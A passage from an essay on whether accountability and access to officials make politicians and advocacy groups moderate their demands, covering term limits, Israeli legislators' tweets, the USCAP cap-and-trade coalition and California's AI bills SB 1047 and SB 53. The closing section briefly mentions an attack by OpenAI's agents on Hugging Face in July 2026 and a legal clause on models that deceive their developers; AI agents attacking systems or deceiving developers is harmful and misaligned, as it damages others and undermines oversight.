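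The timing of elections is weak evidence that fear of losing office was not the main reason for the switches. Of the six senators, only Heller was up for reelection the following year. McCain, Murkowski and Portman had won new six-year terms in November 2016, and McCain had just learned that he had brain cancer. Seven other Republican senators who had voted for repeal in 2015 were also up for reelection in 2018, and none of them switched. But most of those seven came from safely Republican states, where the greater danger was a primary challenge from someone more eager to repeal the law.

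Republicans had promised repeal for seven years, so in the 2017 vote they also had to choose between blame for breaking the promise, the kind of blame Sartori had in mind, and blame for a bad outcome if they kept it. Werner and Fram quote Senator Ben Sasse, who was disappointed by the vote and said there was still a long way to go "both in health policy and in honesty". Of the senators who had voted for the 2015 bill, 42 voted for repeal again and six voted against it, at the risk of looking dishonest.

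Those 42 votes are weaker evidence than they look. Capito, Collins and Murkowski had come out against repeal without a replacement the week before, and with 52 seats the Republicans could lose only two votes and still pass the bill. The rest of the party could therefore support repeal at almost as little risk as in 2015. Alexander, Heller, McCain and Portman voted no even though the bill was likely to fail either way. They may have expected voters to care about the vote itself now that repeal was a real possibility, or just thought it was a bad bill.

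### When a politician cannot run again

Term limits come closer to changing accountability alone. A governor who cannot run again keeps every power of the office, but voters can no longer remove her. Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied American governors from 1950 to 1986 in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995). They found that taxes and spending rose under Democratic governors when a term limit prevented them from running again, but did not find the same response under Republicans.

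This suggests that the next election had been restraining the Democrats, so accountability can have an effect of its own. The effect is less general than it might seem, because a governor in her last term may still want a Senate seat, a good reputation or a successor from her own party. A higher tax is also not necessarily an extreme policy. Any increase departs from existing policy, but a small one is not comparable to a ban on an industry's main product.

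Members of Congress who are about to retire provide a similar test. In a 1993 study of the House of Representatives, John Lott and Stephen Bronars found that members in their last term voted less often but did not vote very differently. Later researchers have disputed this and found some shift in how departing members vote, but nobody has found that politicians generally become radicals once they no longer have to face voters. Most were apparently already taking roughly the positions they wanted, which is also the simplest explanation for Sanders.

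### Ministers and backbenchers in Israel

Another way to separate the two causes is to compare people in the same government who have different jobs. A minister and a backbencher from one party face the voters together, but the minister runs a department and takes the blame when it performs badly. *Populists in power* (Tzelgov and Wilson, 2026) makes this comparison in Israel. The comparison refines the research on the inclusion-moderation thesis, most of which treats a party as a single actor.

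The data were tweets that 169 members of the Israeli parliament, from 15 parties, posted between April 2015 and July 2022. Research assistants coded 5,586 tweets by hand, and a neural network trained on those tweets then classified hundreds of thousands more. A tweet counted as populist if it praised the people as a single body and attacked either an elite or an out-group, such as immigrants or a minority. About 3 per cent qualified. The share rose from under 1 per cent in 2015 to between 4 and 5 per cent in 2022, so the analysis had to control for this trend as well as for each legislator's party, sex and age.

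The odds that a coalition member's tweet was populist were about 65 per cent lower than for an opposition member's. The result depended on the legislator's job, and it was different again for the populist radical right parties:

| Position | Odds of a populist tweet, all parties | Odds of a populist tweet, radical right parties |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | 72% lower than opposition | 47% lower than opposition |
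| Coalition backbencher | 55% lower than opposition | No clear difference from opposition |

The article's text gives 53 per cent for radical right ministers, but its reported odds ratio of 0.535 means the odds were about 47 per cent lower.

Radical right backbenchers were therefore as populist in government as in opposition, even though they had influence. The coalition that Naftali Bennett formed in 2021 had 61 of the 120 seats, so any one member could end its majority by leaving. Idit Silman, a backbencher from Bennett's party, did so in April 2022. Tzelgov and Wilson attribute the defections from the party to a belief that it was abandoning its religious and right-wing principles.

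These backbenchers had a lot of influence but were not moderate. They could bring down a government, which is different from being able to get a policy adopted. In the model, an actor moderates because an extreme demand is less likely to become law. A backbencher who threatens to leave gains nothing from sounding reasonable, and may need to sound angry for the threat to be believed.

Accountability could explain the ministers' restraint, but Tzelgov and Wilson explain it differently. They argue that running a department leaves less time for radicalism, and that ministers have to work with officials, international institutions and other parties' leaders if they want to keep their place among them. Neither reason requires a minister to fear blame for bad results. Party leaders may also have given the ministries to people who were already more moderate. The analysis accounts for differences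 between parties but not for lasting differences between individuals in the same party, so it can't rule this out.

Ministers may also stay silent while backbenchers speak out because they have divided the work, as Poggia and Stauffer did in Geneva. Tzelgov and Wilson doubt that Israel's radical right parties were capable of this, because they split too often and their members attacked one another in public. Bezalel Smotrich, for example, showed little sign of following a common plan. As a backbencher in 2018, he accused the government of capitulating to Germany and the European Union over a Palestinian village. When his party later broke up, he turned on its former leader, Bennett.

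The study is about language, and a minister can stop using insults and still demand the same law. Bernhard's findings in Geneva suggest that this happens. The study is therefore better evidence about how people in office talk than about what they ask for.

### How accountability affects judgement

Psychologists can control accountability directly by telling some participants in an experiment that they will have to justify themselves. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed several decades of such experiments and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. It helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps most when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reach a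 decision than in what they decide.

A 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger shows why the first two conditions matter. Participants who knew their audience's political views moved their own stated views closer to the audience's. Those who did not know the audience's views considered more sides of the question. Those who had committed to an opinion before learning they would have to defend it mainly looked for reasons they had been right.

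Accountability can make people more extreme if their audience is extreme. A senator who answers mainly to primary voters, or a campaign group that answers to committed donors, usually knows what those voters or donors think and will be tempted to agree with them. Accountability leads people to make moderate demands only if those who can penalize them want moderate policies or will notice bad results. Voters in a general election are more likely to do so than activists at an annual meeting, but they don't always.

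Most political accountability also comes after the decision, when it improves judgement least. The classic demonstration is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to act as a financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions of a company should receive $10 million for research, while others were told a predecessor had chosen. They then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

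Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it fail then gave it about $13 million on average. The average was below $10 million when someone else had made the earlier choice or when that choice had turned out well. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course when they are personally responsible for it, apparently because they want to prove that the first decision was sound.

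Personal responsibility of this kind is not quite the same as accountability for results, since the students had no job to lose. Frederick Fox and Staw added the threat of job loss three years later in *The Trapped Administrator*. Their participants played an administrator whose policy was going badly. Those who were told that their job was insecure and that others had resisted the policy were more inclined to persist with it.

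Accountability can make a government look moderate without making it sensible. A minister who defends a failing law looks moderate on any scale that measures distance from existing policy, but she may be defending it only because she introduced it. A group that helped write an AI law would be similarly tempted to defend it against a stronger replacement, and its modest demands would then reflect pride more than knowledge.

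Holding people accountable for how they decide seems to reduce the problem. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less money into a failing product if they expected others to judge how they made the decision. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that when people had to explain how they reached their judgements, their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Holding people accountable only for accuracy did not help and sometimes made their judgements worse.

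A longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2017), qualified this. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The second group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. The questions resolved within months, so forecasters could find out that they had been wrong and adjust.

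People who make demands about AI rarely get such feedback. If a country bans superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, its citizens will not know whether the ban prevented one. The same is true if it adopts only audits, though supporters of audits will claim success. Accountability for results can discipline a group on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether companies comply with a reporting law or leave the state. On the larger question of whether a policy prevents disaster, the group could at least publish its reasoning and say in advance what would change its mind.

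## How access changes what advocacy groups ask for

Voters cannot remove an advocacy group, so the fear of losing an election affects it only through other people. The group still depends on funders to pay its staff, members to supply dues and volunteers, officials to consult it, and allied legislators to sponsor its bills. All of them can hurt the group, though usually for reasons that have little to do with whether its policies worked.

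### Whom a group answers to

Most campaigning organisations need outside money. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, surveyed national associations in 1980 and 1981 and traced much of the growth in citizen groups to patrons such as foundations, wealthy individuals and government agencies. Before the next grant is due, a foundation can easily tell whether a group carried out the plan it paid for, but seldom whether a law did any good. The political scientist Theda Skocpol warned in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that organisations with large paid staffs find it easy to believe that whatever attracts the next grant will also advance the cause. Foundations also shape a group's work before it starts. Luers (2013), who worked for a foundation, attributed climate advocates' failure to engage the public partly to funders' preference for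 policy and technical work.

Members notice a compromise as soon as their group accepts it, but the results of a law may take years to appear and have many causes, so members are more likely to leave over a compromise than over a bad law. Officials can punish a group for inaccurate advice, because a civil servant who repeats a wrong number is soon embarrassed. They can also stop calling a group that leaks a draft or insults the minister.

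| Audience | What it can withdraw | Response to a bad policy result | Response to disloyalty or bad manners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Grants | Weak and slow, unless they evaluate the policy itself | Strong if the group abandons the agreed plan |
| Members | Dues, volunteers | Weak, since they can rarely trace the result to the group | Strong if the group seems to have sold out |
| Officials | Meetings, early drafts | Strong if the group's advice was wrong | Strong |
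| Allied legislators | Sponsorship, votes | Strongest, since voters may blame them | Strong if the group attacks a deal they made |

These entries are judgements about each audience's incentives, and individual funders or officials may behave differently. A legislator whom voters blame for a bad law can refuse to work again with the group that asked for it, so a group with allies in a legislature is slightly and indirectly accountable for results. With the other audiences, a group is usually safest demanding what it has led them to expect.

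### Usable proposals in exchange for access

The British political scientist Wyn Grant introduced the distinction between insider and outsider groups in 1978. Governments regard insider groups as legitimate and consult them regularly. Some outsider groups can't get this recognition, and others don't want it because they would have to accept officials' rules about how to argue and when to stop.

In *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994) revised the distinction between insider and outsider groups by separating a group's strategy from its status, since a group can behave like an insider and still be ignored. They also distinguished consultation from bargaining and negotiation. Even under Margaret Thatcher, British governments consulted widely, but relatively few groups had a privileged position. A ministry might invite hundreds of organisations to comment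 on a draft and change it for only a handful, so an invitation to comment is weak evidence of influence.

Maloney and colleagues describe the relationship as an exchange in which the government offers a chance to shape policy and the group offers expertise, credibility, or its members' cooperation in carrying the policy out. Britain's National Farmers' Union is the usual example of a group with plenty to offer. An official writing a rule on pesticides can use the union's estimate of what farmers could comply with, but not a demand to abolish pesticides if her minister has ruled that out. A group that wants to stay useful to her will therefore ask for something she is allowed to consider.

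Officials' interest in a subject can also come first. Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2011) found that the number of lobbyists working on an issue in Washington rises with the number of congressional hearings on it. So a group that has made the same demand for ten years may find officials willing to listen simply because Congress has taken up its subject.

### Do established groups grow cautious?

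An older explanation attributes caution to the organisation itself. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied the German Social Democrats, a revolutionary party that had acquired newspapers, offices and thousands of paid officials. He argued that any large organisation needs full-time leaders, who come to depend on it for their income and status and then avoid risks that might destroy it. By this reasoning, a protest group with paid staff and an office could become cautious without any access to government.

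*Poor People's Movements* (1977), by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, studies four American movements of the unemployed, industrial workers, black southerners and welfare recipients. It argues that poor people won concessions through strikes, riots and other disruption, while organisers wrongly credited formal membership organisations. In this account, officials encouraged the mistake by recognising the organisations' leaders and inviting them to meetings, which took them away from the protests that had made officials listen. This implies that a group can lose influence by gaining access. Piven and Cloward were not neutral observers, since they had helped to plan the welfare rights campaign and had argued with its leaders over whether disruption or formal organisation won concessions.

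Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash accepted in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966) that many groups follow Michels's path, but denied that all must. A movement organisation also responds to public feeling, rival groups, and its own successes and failures, and it may split, merge, disappear or become more radical. Entrenched leadership, Michels's own mechanism, can even make an organisation more radical if the leaders are more radical than the members and the members are too apathetic to stop them.

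The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, one of the cases behind their article, shows that a group can appear to radicalise partly because the law around it has changed. The United States repealed Prohibition in 1933, and drinking became respectable among the middle-class Americans who had once supported the union. Joseph Gusfield's 1955 study found that the union kept its commitment to abstinence, drew more of its leaders from lower social classes, and directed its anger at respectable moderate drinkers. Its tone and membership had changed, but much of the growing distance between its demand and existing policy came from the change in the law.

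### Selection and adaptation

Advocacy groups with access to officials, like parties in government, could be more moderate than outsiders for two reasons. Officials may admit groups that are already moderate (selection), or groups may become moderate after they get in (adaptation). Suppose ten groups make demands of size 1 to 10 and officials admit the three mildest. The insiders' average demand is then 2 and the outsiders' is 7, although no group has changed. If the three insiders had instead started at 6, 7 and 8 and come down to 1, 2 and 3 after their first meetings, a survey taken afterwards would find the same averages.

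Groups may also moderate their demands before they gain access, in the hope of getting it. The Swiss People's Party seems to have softened its tone in the same way before it regained a seat in government. A before-and-after comparison that began on the day of the first meeting would miss this earlier change.

Telling these explanations apart would take at least four kinds of data:

- Dated records of what each group asked for, beginning several years before it had access.
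- The same records for similar groups that sought access and failed.
- Cases in which access changed for reasons unrelated to the group, such as an ally's retirement.
- The names of leaders and staff, to show whether people changed their minds or moderates replaced them.

Evidence for adaptation would be that groups reduced their demands after an unplanned gain in access, while groups that stayed outside made no similar reduction. The evidence would be stronger if the groups that gained access raised their demands again after losing it. Under pure selection, each group's demands would stay the same and only the list of invited groups would change.

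Existing studies have carried out parts of this design. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political organisation request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Some offices, chosen at random, were told that the attendees were campaign donors, while the rest were told only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The organisation sought support for the same bill in every case, so the difference can't be explained by how moderate its request was. Officials evidently also select on money, and if donors are moderate, this may indirectly make the groups that gain access moderate too.

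*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, reports that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator earned about 24 per cent less after that senator left Congress. The paper measures the value of a connection rather than what groups demanded, but a researcher could use the same departures to test whether groups ask for more after losing a connection in the Senate.

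*Before the Roll Call* examined dozens of provisions in two complicated bills and found that groups that lobbied committee staff were more likely to get what they wanted, while conflict among groups made success less likely. Talking to staff may have helped, or staff may have been more willing to talk to groups with easy requests. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) found that groups with more resources were no more likely than poorer ones to be on the winning side, partly because money tended to be evenly split on each issue. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a book from the same research project, followed 98 issues and found that about 60 per cent of the campaigns changed nothing. When so many campaigns fail, one failure is weak evidence against either modest or drastic demands.

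*Does Money Buy Power* also observed that poorer citizen groups often work with richer business organisations, contributing members and public legitimacy. American environmental groups formed such an alliance before their largest attempt to pass a climate law.

### The US Climate Action Partnership

The attempt concerned cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit, and lets companies trade them. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in January 2007, brought more than two dozen corporations together with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and a few other large environmental organisations. Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) reports that members paid $100,000 a year and committed their chief executives to long negotiations over a bill they could all support.

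USCAP published its *Blueprint for Legislative Action* on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president. Members presented the plan to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, as Petroleum Economist's *US* (2009) reported. According to USCAP's *Summary Overview*, federal policymakers had asked for a detailed consensus that could inform legislation, which makes the plan a nearly pure example of the insider's exchange.

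USCAP's long-term goal was to cut emissions by 80 per cent from 2005 levels by 2050, which NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* lists as its first highlight. The terms for the first decade were much easier on industry. USCAP's *Summary Overview* (2009) set a target for 2020 of 14 to 20 per cent below 2005 levels. Companies would get free permits at first. They could also use offsets, which are credits for paying someone outside the system to reduce emissions. Carbon Tax Center's *USCAP blueprint chorus sings complex tune to half empty caucus room* (2009) puts the amount of offsets at 1.5 billion tons.

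The United States emitted roughly 7.1 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2005, so the 2020 target required a cut of 1 to 1.4 billion tons. If companies had used all 1.5 billion tons of offsets in that year, the country could have met the target while emitting as much as it had in 2005. Offsets that paid for real reductions elsewhere would still have helped the climate, but critics doubted that the reductions would be real. ThinkProgress criticized the plan in *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan*. EDF's president, Fred Krupp, had made concessions to keep the cap, the part he cared about most. He defended the plan on the ground that "the cap is the key" in EDF's *Breakthrough Climate Change Agreement Opens Door for Federal Action in 2009*.

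Groups' existing views on working with business explain a good deal about which ones joined USCAP. Krupp had publicly argued for working with business since 1986, and EDF had helped the first Bush administration design a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth distrusted such bargains and stayed away. The National Wildlife Federation joined but left in early 2009, which narrowed the range of opinion within the coalition.

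Environmental groups also adapted their demands. Many environmentalists had come to favour auctioning permits before the negotiations, but Skocpol finds that the groups in USCAP "steadily gave ground" on free permits and offsets through 2009 and 2010. By spring 2010, the Senate negotiators whom USCAP supported were willing to end the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The groups therefore risked losing some existing policy to get a new law, much as supporters of a federal AI law might have to accept preemption of state laws.

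She attributes the concessions to an uneven bargain. A corporation could help write a favourable bill inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the same bill. Environmental groups couldn't hedge like this, because the coalition would have collapsed if they had campaigned for tougher terms than they had just agreed to. They also needed a law more than the companies did. A group in that position will keep conceding even if it expects no blame for the result.

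Researchers disagree about how much the companies wanted a law. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, criticises scholars for assuming that firms preferred market-based regulation to no regulation. A later commentary, *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press), responds that some oil companies had a real commercial interest in carbon pricing because it would help their natural gas take customers from coal. Both could be right about different firms. If Grumbach is right about most of them, the environmental groups made concessions for support that companies gave partly as a precaution.

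### What the concessions bought

The House passed a bill along these lines, named after Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. If four of those Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed by one vote. A coalition that won over even a few of them may therefore have secured its passage, though nobody knows how they would have voted on a stronger bill.

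Opponents then spent the summer attacking it. NRDC's Dan Lashof complained in Grist's *Lessons from Senate climate fail* (2010) that the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, had branded a "very moderate" bill a radical government takeover of the energy industry. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, but no Republican would support any version, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on it in July 2010.

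USCAP had judged feasibility largely by what its corporate members would accept, assuming that Republicans would follow business. But by 2010, many Republican senators had more to fear from conservative primary voters than from chief executives. Free permits were valuable to power companies but did nothing for those voters, so more concessions of this kind were unlikely to help.

Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that raised $47 million to campaign for Obama's health reform. The coalition asked for a public insurance plan to compete with private insurers, which was more than the Senate's main negotiators would accept but well short of insurance run entirely by the government. When the public plan had no chance of passing, the coalition dropped it and kept pressing Congress to pass the rest. The climate campaign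 spent more but had no comparable network in the states to keep pushing once the insiders' deal stalled.

Her argument is mainly about organisation, although the comparison is often taken to mean that environmentalists should have asked for more. The health coalition itself made a fairly moderate demand and then moderated it further. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Democrats could pass health reform without any Republican votes, but the climate bill needed some because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it.

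Eric Pooley, a journalist who had joined EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was only one part of a campaign meant to combine inside bargaining with outside pressure. He credited it with breaking business's veto over climate laws and getting the bill through the House. He thought the strategy was sound but poorly executed. But he conceded that many groups with strong local networks stayed out of the campaign because the bill's substance did not excite them. This weakens his defence, because the compromises that attracted companies had put off the people who were supposed to supply the outside pressure.

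In his reply in Grist, the climate blogger Joe Romm put more of the blame on Obama and the 60-vote rule. He pointed to a March 2009 meeting at which Reid suggested passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes. Krupp and Jim Rogers, the head of Duke Energy, talked Reid out of it. According to the account Romm quotes, Rogers saw the 60-vote threshold as insurance that the bill would meet his company's terms. If reconciliation was available, the environmentalists lost their best chance to pass the bill because they stayed loyal to their partners.

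Reconciliation probably wasn't available. Skocpol answered that more than two dozen Democrats voted in April 2009 to rule it out for climate legislation. Democrats and their allies held 58 seats at the time, so at most 33 were open to it. Some of the others might have voted for the bill itself if their leaders had insisted, but even with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, Reid would have had to win back at least 17 of them.

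In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, David Roberts agreed with most of Skocpol's criticisms but warned against reading too much into the outcome. Without the filibuster or the recession, he thought, the bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy. Bill McKibben of the protest group 350.org questioned whether passing the bill would have been enough. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, he wrote that a partial measure really helped in health care, whereas a small carbon price might do too little for the climate. His objection would hold even if the insiders had judged perfectly what the Senate would pass.

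The failure mostly hurt politicians. Rick Boucher, a Democrat from a coal district in Virginia, had negotiated concessions for the coal industry and voted for the House bill. In November 2010 he lost the seat he had held for 28 years to an opponent who had made the vote a main theme of the campaign. Because the bill never became law, voters were punishing him for supporting it rather than for any effect it had.

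Krupp still ran EDF in August 2012, when he published another appeal for conservatives and environmentalists to agree on climate policy. The Sierra Club, which had come close to supporting USCAP, instead became more hostile to corporations. It had appointed a new director, Michael Brune, in March 2010, four months before Reid gave up, so its harder line was due at least partly to the change of leader.

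## AI safety groups with and without access to lawmakers

Congress never came close to passing another cap-and-trade bill after 2010, so nobody can know what the environmental groups would have asked for on a second attempt. AI safety groups in California did get a second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener carried both bills, and two of the three outside groups that sponsored the first also sponsored the second.

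In California, sponsoring a bill usually means helping to write it and find votes for it. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, credits the three sponsors of SB 1047 with much of its detail. The bill's texts are therefore fairly good evidence of what the sponsors publicly asked for, although Wiener made the final decisions on amendments.

### Two California bills

The table starts with SB 1047 as it stood on 20 March 2024, six weeks after Wiener introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises that version. The second version is the text that Newsom vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The third is SB 53 as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the month Newsom signed the bill.

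| Provision | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or similarly capable | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Certify under penalty of perjury that hazardous capabilities can be ruled out, or adopt safeguards; no training if an unreasonable risk remains | Adopt safeguards and a written safety protocol, and take reasonable care | No separate duty |
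| Ability to shut a model down | Required unless the developer can certify safety | Required | Not required |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | State accredits outside certifiers | Every year from 2026 | None |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | New Board of Frontier Models | Emergency office collects reports; technology department advises |
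| Operators of large computing clusters | Must identify customers who could train such models | Same | No duties |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The bill lost its most drastic provision before the veto. In March 2024, it would have barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. By August, it restricted only use and release. Not all the amendments weakened the bill, as the yearly independent audit was also added later.

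SB 53 then removed most of what remained of SB 1047. For a model whose training computing power cost $500 million, the August version of SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million. This comparison slightly overstates SB 1047's strength, because its large fines applied only when a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets California fine a large developer just for failing to publish a document.

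A large developer must also follow the safety framework it publishes and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. But the law sets no standard for the framework, so a company can comply while committing to little.

SB 53 also defines a serious incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a report of a frontier model's theft if the theft clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt, while SB 53 requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under SB 53 and would have to qualify under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. A draft from July 2025 also covered loss of control that damaged property, which would have fit the attack better.

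### What the sponsors gave up, and why

Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced it on SB 53. According to Encode's staff biography *Nathan Calvin*, Calvin led the CAIS Action Fund's work with Wiener on SB 1047 before he joined Encode. The milder bill, SB 53, was therefore an adaptation by groups, and some staff, who had backed the stronger one.

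SB 53 was at first even narrower than the law Newsom signed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes a bill covering whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed yearly outside audits, delayed until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

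The audits lasted less than two months. The committee's September analysis lists them first among the provisions that had gone "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes:

- the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million;
- contractors lost their whistleblower protection;
- the Attorney General lost the power to update which developers the law covers.

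However, one change broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk. The July draft covered risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final version lowered that threshold to 50.

None of the sponsors presented SB 53 as a retreat. In an Encode AI press release (2025), the group's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the bill reflected "a common-sense consensus", and Calvin welcomed a law that made companies' voluntary commitments binding. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project noted that the expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto had recommended transparency. Senator Wiener's office added that common rules would make competition between developers fairer. These are good reasons to support what the bill contained, but they don't explain why the ban on unreasonably risky releases was dropped.

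In its newsletter *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. It thought SB 53 was more likely to become law because the bill required only transparency and followed the advice of the governor's experts. It blamed the 2024 veto of SB 1047 on industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders.

That explanation fits better than part of Newsom's own. He wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since small models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it spares smaller companies most of the duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised the same objection to SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. If narrow coverage had been the obstacle, Newsom should have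 vetoed SB 53 too. He had also complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, which the expert report did address. But the report also recommended independent evaluation, and SB 53 still ended up without the audits.

The concessions mainly changed how companies objected. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and other opponents had loudly attacked SB 1047 over liability. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that critics of SB 53 instead complained about paperwork and trade secrets, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. Calvin said some of them were "never going to be happy". Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments without opposing it outright. This opposition was mild enough for a governor who wanted to sign the bill to do so.

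Some activists instead concluded from the veto that the groups might as well have asked for a pause, since they saw SB 1047 as already a compromise and the industry had fought it as if it were a ban. The passage of SB 53 is fair evidence against the claim that no compromise could ever pass. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that companies accept only rules that require little change from them, because much of SB 53 describes things that the leading developers had already promised to do.

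Influence is clearly the best explanation for why Encode asked for less after the veto of SB 1047. It wanted a law, and it had learned from the veto what this governor would refuse and how quickly the chance of success fell as its demand grew. Accountability for results can't explain the change, because SB 1047 never took effect and so produced no results to blame on its sponsors. Gaining access doesn't explain it either, because Encode already had access to Wiener in 2024.

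Encode did face consequences for its influence. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company was in litigation with Elon Musk and wanted information about Encode's funding and its communications on the bill. An experience like that might make a small organisation more cautious, but it came before the law had any good or bad effects.

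A change of belief is a poor explanation, because several supporters still wanted stronger measures. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed SB 1047 and called SB 53's transparency rules an important step, then signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. The committee listed the Future of Life Institute as a registered supporter of SB 53 on 11 September, about six weeks before the institute launched that call.

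### After the summer of 2026

If Encode asked for less in 2025 because it could get no more, it should have asked for more once incidents made lawmakers receptive. Its name is on five texts from 2024 to 2026:

| Date | Text | Independent audits | Limits on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Every year from 2026 | No release at unreasonable risk |
| Early 2025 | SB 53, early version | None | None |
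| July 2025 | SB 53 with committee amendments | Every year from 2030 | None |
| September 2025 | SB 53, final version | None | None |
| September 2026 | Joint letter to Senate leaders | Mandatory | No separate request |

The group asked for less after the veto and for more again within two years, as one would expect if its ideal policy stayed much the same while the obstacles changed. The 2026 letter also called for the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. SB 53 had deliberately left out such standards, which could in practice lead to limits on release.

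The incidents are harder to credit for the demand for audits, because audits were already in SB 53 a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Illinois has since made audits law, which made it politically easier to ask Congress for the same thing and brought existing policy closer to the demand. Even after the incidents, the groups with access did not explicitly ask in their joint letter for the power to stop a release, which had been in SB 1047 in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation did ask for emergency halts in August 2026, so at least one of these groups was willing to go further under its own name.

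The gap may exist simply because large coalitions are slow, and twenty organisations can't easily renegotiate a common position eight weeks after an incident. The test would be fairer in 2027, when the groups have had time to decide what they think the incidents justify and the new Congress has told them what it will consider.

Preemption shows more clearly how access affects a demand, because groups inside and outside the negotiations were defending the same state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Encode organised five open letters against this in six weeks. By its own count, the letters represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

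In 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year freeze in the large draft that preceded their FRONTIER Act. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, gathered more than 130 organisations to ask congressional leaders to reject the draft. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, the signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity. They argued that only states were enforcing protections for the public, and that the confusing patchwork of state laws industry warned about did not exist.

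The AI safety groups' September letter opposed only weak preemption, leaving room for a federal law that overrides state laws but is at least as strict. The coalitions probably differed mostly because they wanted different things from Congress. A consumer or environmental group satisfied with state enforcement gains nothing by trading it away. Encode wanted a federal standard, and industry most wanted preemption in return. SB 53 had already involved a similar, smaller trade, since it stops Californian cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

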